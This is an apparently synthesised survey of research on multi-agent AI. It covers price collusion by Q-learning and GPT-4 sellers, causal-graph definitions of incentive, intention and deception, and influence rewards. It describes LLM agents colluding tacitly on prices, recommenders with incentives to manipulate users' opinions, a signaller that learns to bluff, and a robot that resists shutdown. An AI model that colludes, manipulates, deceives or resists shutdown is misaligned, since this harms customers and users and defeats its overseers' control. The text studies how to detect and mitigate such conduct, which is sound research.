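Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and confirmed its main findings. Prices averaged 0.67 on their scale, and a forced price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze the sellers' policies and looked for other explanations.

Once learning stops, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so the sellers must eventually settle on fixed prices or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers, all 225 starting points led to the same prices or cycle. These sellers return to their old prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that they have noticed cheating. Calvano and colleagues had seen the same property in 92% of their runs, but interpreted it as an ability to restart cooperation.

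The researchers also forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the other seller cut its price, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had found the same earlier. Cutting a price in response to an increase seems odd for a punishment, but it doesn't rule out punishment, because a rule could in principle punish any change.

The strongest evidence comes from calculating the best possible plan against each frozen seller. Cutting the price once and then returning to the old policy is a poor plan, but a seller that anticipates its partner's reactions and keeps adjusting to them could earn 17.5% more on average than with its learned policy. In all but one of the pairs, at least one seller could have gained this way. This suggests that prices stay high largely because neither seller has learned how to profit from undercutting, which is one of the two explanations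 for cooperation in the third question of the first section.

Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their runs ended in a Nash equilibrium on the path of play, and that sellers gave up only 0.2% of profit on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that this figure measures the gain from changing one price and then returning to the learned policy, which would make the two results compatible. Training also explains part of the difference. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4%, though this is a small sample.

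In a later paper, Calvano and colleagues defended their view that the collusion is genuine, arguing in part that it depends on how patient the sellers are. The audit kept the discount factor, which represents this patience, at 0.95 throughout, so it doesn't address their argument.

Customers pay the same high prices under either explanation, but the remedies differ. A regulator looking for threats might not find any. Separating the sellers might work better, because prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13 when the researchers paired sellers from different runs that could no longer learn. If the sellers can keep learning, though, the rematching experiment by Calvano and colleagues suggests that prices would rise again.

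### Sellers that run on language models

Language models avoid the problem of training time because they can set prices straight away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave itself notes for the next round. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

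Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that it should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and reminded it that a lower price usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that a lower price usually sells more, so the missing reminder doesn't explain the difference.

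The researchers tested whether fear of a price war was part of the reason. They went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose its price again. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, in a market where the monopoly price is about 0.92 above cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both edits also erased the agent's notes. Erasing them might have affected its price, but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

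The agents also reacted to each other's prices. With the first prompt, when a rival's price was 1 lower, an agent's price in the next round was about 0.10 lower, compared with 0.02 for the second prompt. Fish and colleagues interpret this as consistent with rewards and punishments. But as the Q-learning dispute shows, such a pattern does not establish that undercutting would be unprofitable.

The main result also held for a newer model, GPT-5.2, at high reasoning effort. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which language-model firms with a memory divided several product markets between them without communicating. Models that can communicate may collude openly, as they did in a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs that Fish and colleagues cite.

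When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, it answered no. A shopkeeper who got the same answer could believe it and still take part in what amounts to a cartel. Competition law is poorly suited to such cases because it mostly targets explicit agreements.

### A ban on charging loyal customers more

Some home insurers in Britain attract new customers with a low price and raise it at renewal. The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban firms from charging new and existing customers different prices, and expected this to leave customers better off on average. Hammond and colleagues built a causal game to examine the proposed ban.

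In the model, two firms sell a policy that costs £206 to provide and is worth £296 to a customer. Savvy customers, who make up 72% of the market, switch firms if they would save more than the £38 that switching costs them in time and effort. The other 28% are inert and never switch. Firm 1 starts with 60% of customers and firm 2 with 40%. The firms know which firm a customer is with, but not whether the customer is savvy.

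In the graph, an arrow runs from the customer's current firm to each firm's pricing decision. The ban removes both arrows, because a price can no longer depend on whether the customer is new. Firms know about the ban before they set their prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention.

Before the ban, firms charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. Switching would save a savvy customer £38 but take effort they value at £38, so they have no reason to switch. Each customer's benefit is £296 − £244 = £52.

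Hammond and colleagues report that after the ban, firm 1 charges £288 and firm 2 charges £250, and the average benefit falls to £23.12. They attribute this to firms doing better by charging high prices to customers who won't leave than by competing for those who might. They report that if the government also removes switching costs, both firms charge £224 and the average benefit rises to £72.

### Checking the insurance figures

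The printed prices give a slightly different average. Firm 1's customers have a benefit of £8 and firm 2's have £46, so the average is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 46 = £23.20.

More seriously, these prices are not an equilibrium. They differ by exactly £38, so firm 1's savvy customers are indifferent between staying and switching. These customers make up 0.6 × 0.72 = 43.2% of the market. Whether they stay or switch, one of the firms can gain by cutting its price by £1, as the table shows. Profits are in pounds per customer in the whole market.

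| Firm 1's savvy customers | Firm that gains from a cut | Profit at the printed price | Profit after a £1 cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Firm 2 | 0.4 × 44 = 17.6 | 0.832 × 43 = 35.8 |
| Switch | Firm 1 | 0.168 × 82 = 13.8 | 0.6 × 81 = 48.6 |

If only some of them switch, at least one firm still gains from a cut.

No other pair of fixed prices is an equilibrium either. If the prices differ by less than £38, the cheaper firm can raise its price without losing customers, unless both firms already charge the maximum of £296. In that case, firm 2 gains by cutting its price to £257 and attracting firm 1's savvy customers. If the prices differ by more than £38, either the cheaper firm can charge a little more or the more expensive firm gains by winning back its savvy customers. So in any equilibrium, at least one firm must choose its price at random.

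Eliminating prices that can never be worth charging still gives an upper limit on how much customers could gain. Done step by step, this leaves firm 1 charging at least £286 and firm 2 at least £249. Firm 1 can then be sure of earning about 0.6 × £80 = £48, and firm 2 about 0.4 × £90 = £36, or £84 together. Since a policy is worth £90 more than it costs to provide, customers receive at most about £90 − £84 = £6 on average.

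The prices for free switching fail the same test. If both firms charge £224, firm 2 earns 7.2 but could earn 14.1 by charging £223. If inert customers still never switch, the firms earn about 15 and 14 in equilibrium, which leaves customers about £61. (If inert customers could also switch freely, competition would push prices down to about £206.)

| Average benefit to customers | Hammond and colleagues | Recalculated |
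|---|---|---|
| No ban | £52 | £52 |
| Ban | £23.12 | At most about £6 |
| Ban and free switching | £72 | About £61 |

The paper's main conclusions therefore hold, since in this model the ban alone hurts customers and the ban with free switching helps them. But the printed amounts are wrong and greatly understate the harm from the ban alone.

The paper's finding that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points does not hold, because it averages over several supposed equilibria, including some in which indifferent customers leave their firm before the ban. Those outcomes are not equilibria, since the firm could keep these customers by lowering its renewal price from £244 to £243.

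### What each method could find

Calvano and colleagues could not have predicted their result from a graph of the market they simulated, because the graph would not show which equilibrium a pair of Q-learners would approach. The audit found that most pairs had not reached an equilibrium. The researchers could discover this behaviour only by training the sellers, because nobody had specified it in advance.

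The insurance study instead examined the effect of a proposed ban. A simulation could also compare markets with and without the ban, but Q-learners might have particular trouble with this market. After training, they choose a fixed price in each state, while an equilibrium under the ban requires random prices. They might therefore end up in a cycle of price cuts and increases.

The two kinds of result also differ in how easily others can check them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had to train 1,024 new pairs of sellers to examine the claim about punishment. The insurance model fits in a short table, and a few multiplications show that its printed prices are not an equilibrium. The error is not visible in the graph, which has the same nodes and arrows whether or not an equilibrium in fixed prices exists.

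## Deception, intention and incentives defined on a graph

The dispute over pricing programs is partly about what "punish" means. A seller that cuts its price punishes its rival only if it does so to deter undercutting. "Intend", "manipulate" and "deceive" also refer to an agent's reasons, which an observer can't see. Several researchers have used causal graphs to define these words. An analyst can then check whether they apply by changing part of the graph and working out whether the agent would still act the same way.

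### Three kinds of incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies what an agent gains from knowing, responding to or controlling a variable. In one example, a system chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. The user's original opinions shape a model of those opinions, which the system sees before it chooses. The posts and the original opinions affect the user's later opinions. Clicks depend on the posts and the later opinions.

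A variable has value of information if the system could get a higher payoff by observing it before deciding. To test for this, the analyst adds an arrow from the variable to the decision. The analyst then uses d-separation, the path-blocking test from the hiring game, to check whether the variable gives any information about the payoff beyond that in the decision and the system's other observations. The original opinions pass this test because the model of them may be inaccurate. The user's account number has no value of information if it is unrelated to everything else.

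There is a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing the variable would sometimes change the decision. To find one, the analyst deletes the arrows from useless observations to the decision, then looks for a chain of arrows from the variable to the decision. One chain runs from the original opinions through the model to the posts, so the system has an incentive to respond to opinions it doesn't observe directly.

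The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if using its choice of posts to change that variable, without the choice having any other effect, would change its expected payoff under every optimal policy. The test is whether a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the payoff. Users' later opinions lie on such a chain, so the system may gain by making users more emotional if that makes their clicks easier to predict.

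| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Possible | Possible | No |
| Later opinions | Does not apply | No | Possible |
| Account number | No | No | No |

"Possible" means some payoffs and probabilities would create the incentive, and "no" means none would. The graph can't show how strong an incentive is.

Either of the first two incentives can be present without the other. In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school, and race affects grades only through the school. Once the predictor has the school, adding race doesn't improve its predictions, so race has no value of information. But there is a response incentive on race, so every optimal policy treats some applicants differently than it would if their race were different. Hiding the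 school removes this incentive, but race then has value of information, and the predictor would use it if given access.

These results cover one agent making one decision. Such an agent can't do worse by learning more, because it can ignore what it learns. When there are several agents, extra knowledge can hurt the agent that has it, because the others may respond to the fact that it knows.

In an invented used-car sale, a seller can do worse by learning the car's quality if the buyer knows the seller has learned it. A car is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth 7 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, a bad car is worth 1 to the seller and 2 to the buyer, and the price is fixed at 5. If neither knows the quality, they trade, since the car is worth 4 on average to the seller and 6 to the buyer. A seller who secretly learns the quality keeps good cars and sells bad ones, for an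 average of (7 + 5)/2 = 6. But if the buyer knows that the seller knows, the buyer expects any car on offer to be bad and refuses to pay 5. The seller then keeps every car and averages 4, which is less than the 5 it got when neither knew the quality.

### Acting in order to bring something about

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

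An agent may have several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore uses a set of outcomes Y. If π is the agent's policy and π′ is an alternative, the condition is

expected payoff of π ≤ expected payoff of π′ with Y fixed at the values it would have under π.

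Y must also be the smallest set that works, which excludes side effects such as the charity's newsletter. Likewise, the analyst must fix each outcome in as few circumstances as possible, so that lucky outcomes don't count as intended.

An agent intends the means to its ends as well as the ends themselves. A robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on, because it wouldn't need to resist if someone guaranteed that it would stay on. Ward and colleagues prove that the same graph test applies to intention and to instrumental control incentives. An agent can't intend an outcome unless a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its payoff.

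The graph has to represent the world as the agent believes it to be. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't intend to cause it in this way.

### A bluff, checked one condition at a time

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward and others had proposed earlier. One agent deceives another about a statement if

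1. it intentionally causes the other's decision;
2. the other believes the statement, and the statement is false;
3. it does not believe the statement itself.

Belief is also defined in terms of behaviour. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false.

The example is a signalling game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats, and a target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

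In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending, but would get 1 by retreating and being attacked. The target does better by not attacking after a defence, because the signaller is strong nine times out of ten.

Now suppose the signaller is weak, and take the statement "the signaller is strong".

The first condition concerns intention. The signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 by always defending. The honest policy, defending when strong and retreating when weak, would earn 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 against the target's usual policy, but 3 if the target were certain not to attack. In that case honesty would be at least as good as bluffing, so the signaller bluffs in order to prevent an attack.

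The second condition also holds. If the target could see the signaller's strength, it would leave a strong signaller alone and attack a weak one. It doesn't attack, so it acts as though the signaller is strong, which is false.

The third condition holds because the signaller defends whatever its type. Observing that it was weak rather than strong makes no difference to what it does, so by the definition it doesn't believe that it is strong. Taken literally, the definition also implies that it doesn't believe that it is weak, even though it has seen that it is. A definition based on behaviour can detect a belief only if the belief affects what the agent does.

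Sahbane and colleagues then trained a signaller against a target with a fixed policy. Without a safeguard, the signaller learned to bluff. They tried two remedies. One removed the arrow from the signaller's move to the target's decision during training, so the signaller learned as if it couldn't influence the target. The other, called shielding, started from a policy known to be honest and replaced it only with a better one that passed the three-part check in every possible circumstance. Both remedies produced the best honest policy.

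In a second game, the signaller knows which of three numbers is right. It names a number, and the target then bets on one of the three. The signaller usually gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. Its payoff depends entirely on the target's decision, so removing the arrow left the signaller with nothing to learn. Shielding again produced the best honest policy. Removing the arrow prevents deception because it prevents all influence, including teaching and coordination.

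The researchers call this a proof of concept. Both games last one step and are easy to solve by hand. Checking every circumstance would quickly become impractical in larger games, and a developer may not have an honest policy to start from.

### Testing a trained system for intentions

Researchers cannot directly observe a real system's payoffs or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues propose a second definition that uses only behaviour. The experimenter guarantees an outcome in the actual environment and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the outcome was part of its reason for acting. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that finds the best policy after every such intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives a strictly higher payoff.

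They apply the test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was directly in front of the agent instead, the agent still ran to the end, so it did not intend to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course. Both kinds of agent would have behaved the same way in the original levels.

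Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. By the definition, this change means the model had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

The result was harder to interpret in another case, where GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that the model intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or the added sentence may have led it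 to put more weight on avoiding harm.

Both explanations point to a problem with testing language models this way. A sentence added to a prompt to guarantee an outcome also gives the model information and may change its goal. Changing a single number is a cleaner test. Malenfant's experiments did this by varying the cost of a query and finding the value at which each model began making queries. Ward and colleagues' GPT-4 examples are individual conversations with no success rates, so they illustrate the test but don't establish how the model usually behaves.

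The definition of deception can at least help identify what evidence is missing in a given case. A small model trained by Piche and colleagues claimed that scissors beat rock, and a larger model gave up its coins. The larger model acted on a false claim, which fits the second condition. Testing the first condition would require guaranteeing the small model its coins and seeing whether it still made the claim. Testing the third would require checking whether the small model relied on the same false rule in its own decisions.

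### Who decides what goes in the diagram?

All these tests start from a graph that someone has already drawn. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to derive the graph from experiments. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent under this definition, because the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

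In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It slips and ends up on the opposite side a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. If the experimenter makes the mouse slip three quarters of the time, these probabilities swap. A mouse that has had time to learn this will go left, so its choice is a decision.

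The experimenter can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

What counts as an agent depends on whether the experimenter includes the process that made it. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent once its weights stop changing, but that its training process is. By this definition, the pricing programs stopped being agents when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze them.

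The procedure provably recovers the right graph under five assumptions. One is that the agents reach an equilibrium after every change, but the same audit found that most pairs of pricing programs had not reached one even before any change. Another fails in two situations that matter for cooperation. If two agents share a payoff, as when a robot has the same goals as its user, the procedure merges them into one agent. If an agent's choice affects its own payoff only through another agent's reaction to its policy, the procedure doesn't identify the choice as a decision. Opponent-shaping agents, which benefit by changing how a co-player learns, rely on this kind of influence.

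The results also depend on which variables the experimenter measures. If a goal is not among them, the procedure labels its causes as goals. An analyst who left clicks out of the recommender's graph could conclude that changing people's opinions is itself the system's goal.

An analyst who chooses the wrong agents can miss an incentive. In a common design for learning systems, a "critic" predicts the reward from each action, and an "actor" takes the action that the critic rates highest. If the analyst treats only the critic as an agent, its objective is to predict accurately, and the graph test finds no incentive to influence the world. Yet the system as a whole does try to influence the world, a problem that Paul Christiano had raised with the researchers. The incentive shows up when the analyst treats the actor and critic as a single agent. It is also accurate to treat them as two agents,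 but then the incentive tests of Everitt and colleagues don't apply.

Even a graph with the right nodes may be ambiguous. To stop the recommender from manipulating users, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. No chain of arrows then runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the payoff, so the system appears to have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly train such a model on past clicks. People's reactions to posts then affect the predictions, and the system adapts to those reactions after all. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the predictions must leave out the effects of changed opinions, but their graph looks the same whether or not the predictions include these effects.

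Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust these incentive tests only if nothing except the agents' decision rules adapts to other parts of the system. This assumption may be reasonable in the ice and cheese example, but it is harder to defend for a system that developers keep retraining on its users' behaviour.

### How strongly does a system pursue a goal?

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score based on how well a goal predicts what a system does.

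The score is based on a family of imaginary agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of competence and otherwise act as randomly as possible. For a single decision, such an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected payoff). When β is 0, it acts at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The score is the average log-probability of the system's actual choices under the best-fitting member of the family, minus their average log-probability under random guessing.

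Take a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time when it could go left or right. The best-fitting agent also does so 80% of the time, so the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. A system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect.

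MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent tries to reach a target square without being blown off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target, even though the agent still played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score stayed high when they searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the real one did.

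This measure depends on the choice of variables too. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking the actions it takes, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. If a system pursues something nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, which doesn't rule one out.

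Suppose an analyst draws a Prisoner's Dilemma as a one-shot game and treats the co-player as part of the environment. An agent that always cooperates always chooses the worse action for itself, so it gets the maximum score of 0.69 for its own payoff, with a negative β, and looks as if it is trying to minimize that payoff. But if the game is repeated and the co-player plays grim trigger, the same agent may be doing the best it can for itself.

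Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any cheese, or just food, and an analyst has to choose among these descriptions before measuring anything. They also object that if there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any other. This objection is weaker, because the measure gives every policy a score of 0 in that case, which is sensible if the score represents evidence of goal-directedness.

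Rajcic and Søgaard's strongest example has two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goals becomes computationally intractable once agents influence each other. This conclusion is too strong for small games, since the signalling game above involves the same kind of reasoning and takes a few lines to solve. But the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so the objection is serious for agents that act over many steps.

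One proposal is to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents, as researchers do in multi-agent reinforcement learning. Researchers still have to choose how to describe the behaviour they simulate. Before Leibo and colleagues could report that agents in Gathering had learned to defect, they had to decide that firing the beam counted as defection.

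## Steering a group through one agent

In one of their experiments, Sahbane and colleagues kept a signaller honest by training it as if it couldn't influence its target. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead rewarded agents for influencing others. They used Harvest and Cleanup, the games with regrowing apples and a polluted river, in which agents rewarded only for their own apples do badly.

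### A reward for changing what others do

At each step, an agent's reward is αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward, c is its influence, and α and β are weights. To find its influence on a co-player, the agent compares what the co-player is likely to do after the action it actually took with what the co-player would do on average over all the actions it could have taken:

c = Σ p(b | a) · ln( p(b | a) / p(b) ).

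Here, a is the agent's action, and the sum runs over the co-player's possible actions b. The probability p(b) is an average over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent was to choose each one. If the co-player would have behaved the same way whatever the agent did, c is zero.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability. The co-player cooperates 90% of the time after the first action and 10% of the time after the second, so the average is 50%. The first action scores

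0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The second action lowers the co-player's cooperation from 50% to 10%, and it also scores 0.368. An agent therefore earns as much influence reward for destroying cooperation as for creating it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that this reward ignores whether the influence benefits anyone.

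The reward also favours agents that vary their behaviour. If the agent takes the first action 90% of the time, the average rises to 82%. The first action then scores only 0.025, while the second scores 1.238. An agent that always takes the first action scores zero, even if its reliability is the reason the co-player cooperates.

### What the influencers learned

Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C and tried three versions of the influence reward. In the first, some agents, called influencers, move first at each step, and the others see their moves. In the second, agents send each other symbols, and the influence reward trains only the part of the network that chooses the symbols. Both versions need access to the other agents' policies to calculate influence. In the third, each agent instead learns to predict what the others will do. The table shows the group's total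 reward at the end of training.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through moves | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than ordinary agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. The scores come from the best settings the researchers found, with five runs each. For Harvest, they excluded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer harvester makes the group's total misleadingly high.

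The recorded games suggest why influence helped even though the reward does not favor cooperation. In one Cleanup group, the single influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. Agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had grown. They changed their plans because this information was useful, and the changes earned the influencer its reward. However, in the setting that worked best for Cleanup, the researchers also rewarded the other agents for being influenced, so usefulness may not be the only reason they paid attention.

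Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might use its moves to influence others in uncooperative ways. They argue that influencing them through symbols avoids this problem, because listeners choose their moves to maximise the game's ordinary reward and can ignore any symbol that doesn't help. Across 100 training set-ups per game, agents that responded more to symbols also earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits the argument, but groups that learned well for some other reason might also both respond more to symbols and earn more.

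The argument implies only that listening benefits the listener on average. It may be worth following a speaker's symbols even if one in ten is a lie. The researchers expect repeated play to discourage lying, because a liar would lose its influence, but they say this may not hold when agents meet only once.

They also built a test in which one agent is trapped in a box, and another can either free it or just eat apples, which never run out. When rewarded only for the apples it ate, the second agent never opened the box. With the influence reward, it opened the box in 88% of episodes, since freeing the other agent greatly changes what that agent does. But locking a free agent in a box would also change what it does, so the same reward could encourage trapping other agents in a different game.

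Later results are mixed. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, used Cleanup and Harvest to test a reward that combines curiosity with empowerment (an agent's control over what happens next). It found no conclusive evidence that such rewards changed the outcome for agents trained with PPO, though it did not tune the settings. In *MAGIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the advantage to filter influence, so that agents seek influence that helps with the task rather than influence of any kind. They report average improvements of 26.9% over leading earlier methods in a set of simple movement games and 10.1% in StarCraft battles. Their agents share a task, so it is clear what counts as beneficial, but in a social dilemma a designer would have to decide whose benefit counts.

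### Guiding nobody, everybody or one agent

In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether guiding one agent can be enough to lead a whole group to the outcome its operator wants. They give the example of a busy junction, where nobody can instruct every car, but one car that yields at the right moment may help the others coordinate.

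They draw three arrangements as MAIDs and derive a relevance graph for each, to see which agents' decision rules depend on which.

| Arrangement | Who receives guidance | Relevance graph |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organisation | Nobody | Has a cycle |
| Global intervention | Every agent | No cycle, and possibly no arrows at all |
| Targeted intervention | One agent | No cycle |

Games without a cycle are easier to solve, so Liu and colleagues infer that independent learning should work better with either kind of guidance than with none. They prefer guiding one agent because it takes less effort than guiding all of them.

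Their simplest example has two companies that share a warehouse. Each can organise its stock to save space or concentrate on speed.

| | B saves space | B works fast |
|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A works fast | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a Stag Hunt with two equilibria, one where both companies save space and get 9 each, and one where both work fast and get 5 each. Liu and colleagues propose a signal that makes saving space more attractive to company A. Suppose the signal adds 3 to A's payoff for saving space. Company A then gets 12 rather than 6 by saving space if B does too, and 6 rather than 5 if B works fast, so it saves space whatever B does. Company B then does best to save space too, because it gets 9 rather than 6, and the worse equilibrium disappears. If the signal added only 1, A would still work fast when it expected B to, because it would get 5 rather than 4.

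Liu and colleagues measure the causal effect of guidance as the probability of the desired outcome with guidance minus the probability without it. If the companies reach 9, 9 half the time without the bonus of 3 and always reach it with the bonus, the effect is 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, some form of guidance has the largest possible effect and some form does no harm. The second result is trivial, because giving no guidance does no harm. Neither result shows whether training will find the best guidance.

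### How the signal reaches the agent

In the experiments, the guidance consists of an extra reward and a small neural network called the "pre-policy module". Only the guided agent receives the extra reward, which it earns for progress towards a secondary goal. The module takes in the agent's observations and its latest extra reward, and outputs a list of numbers. The agent's main network uses these numbers, along with its other inputs, to evaluate actions. The module and the agent's policy train together to maximise the sum of the task and extra rewards, while the other agents learn from the task reward alone.

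Liu and colleagues call this a "pre-strategy intervention", which they present as a new name for Hammond and colleagues' pre-policy intervention. The original idea is much broader. The insurance ban, for example, was a pre-policy intervention that involved no signal, learned module or chosen agent. Liu and colleagues tested only one particular pre-policy intervention, so their results provide little evidence about such interventions in general.

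### Results in navigation and Hanabi

The first test was a navigation game from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, in which three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The guided agent got an extra reward for being close to one particular landmark.

The second was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They must play each suit in order from 1 to 5, and can give only a limited number of hints. Skilled teams rely on conventions such as "5 Save", which means warning a teammate who holds a 5, because each suit has only one and the teammate might discard it. In the two-player version, the guided agent lost 1 point of extra reward whenever it gave a different hint while its teammate held a 5 without knowing it.

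The researchers compared their method with several alternatives, using five runs of each. The paper shows the scores only as graphs.

- Without guidance, agents rarely followed the Hanabi convention. With it, they followed it consistently.
- With the extra reward but no module, agents reached the secondary goal but did worse at the main task.
- When every agent had the module, the group did about as well at the main task, but each agent often followed the secondary goal less closely. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of giving several agents goals that don't get in each other's way.
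- Two earlier methods, LIIR and LAIES, give every agent an extra reward to help with the main task alone. Both did worse at that task. However, the researchers ran LAIES without one of its two components, which would have needed information that the other methods didn't use.

In four-player Hanabi, the method also did better than guiding no agents or guiding all of them. But with a second Hanabi convention, about which card to discard, it often only matched unguided agents that shared a single network. When the researchers added noise to the agents' observations only after training, the guided agent followed this convention no better than an unguided one with its own network.

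The choice of which agent to guide also matters. In a navigation game with one agent five times faster than the other two, guiding a slow agent helped slightly more than guiding the fast one. Liu and colleagues think this is because the slow agents had the most trouble coordinating with each other. They chose the guided agent by hand in every experiment and have no general rule for choosing it.

### Do the relevance graphs explain the results?

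To check the prediction from the relevance graphs, Liu and colleagues compared independent learning with centralised training, in which agents learn from information about the whole group but still act separately. In the navigation game, guided independent Q-learners did about as well as centrally trained agents and clearly better than unguided independent learners. In Hanabi, guided independent learners matched or beat centrally trained agents.

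The prediction came true, but the reasoning behind it is weaker than that success suggests. The paper first calls games with a cyclic relevance graph "unsolvable" for agents that learn separately, but later says only that such agents have no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. The later claim is correct, because a cycle need not stop learners that keep adjusting to each other from reaching an equilibrium. Independent learners can easily find the equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which has a cyclic relevance graph, and pairs that train together in the matching game with A and B also settle on a letter.

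Guiding one agent also probably doesn't remove the cycle. In the experiments, the guided agent still receives the shared task reward, which depends on what every agent does. By the path test from the hiring game, the guided agent's rule and the other agents' rules are therefore still relevant to each other when agents move simultaneously. The warehouse example has the same problem. The graph is the same for bonuses of 1 and 3 because it doesn't show their size, but only the bonus of 3 frees company A from having to predict company B.

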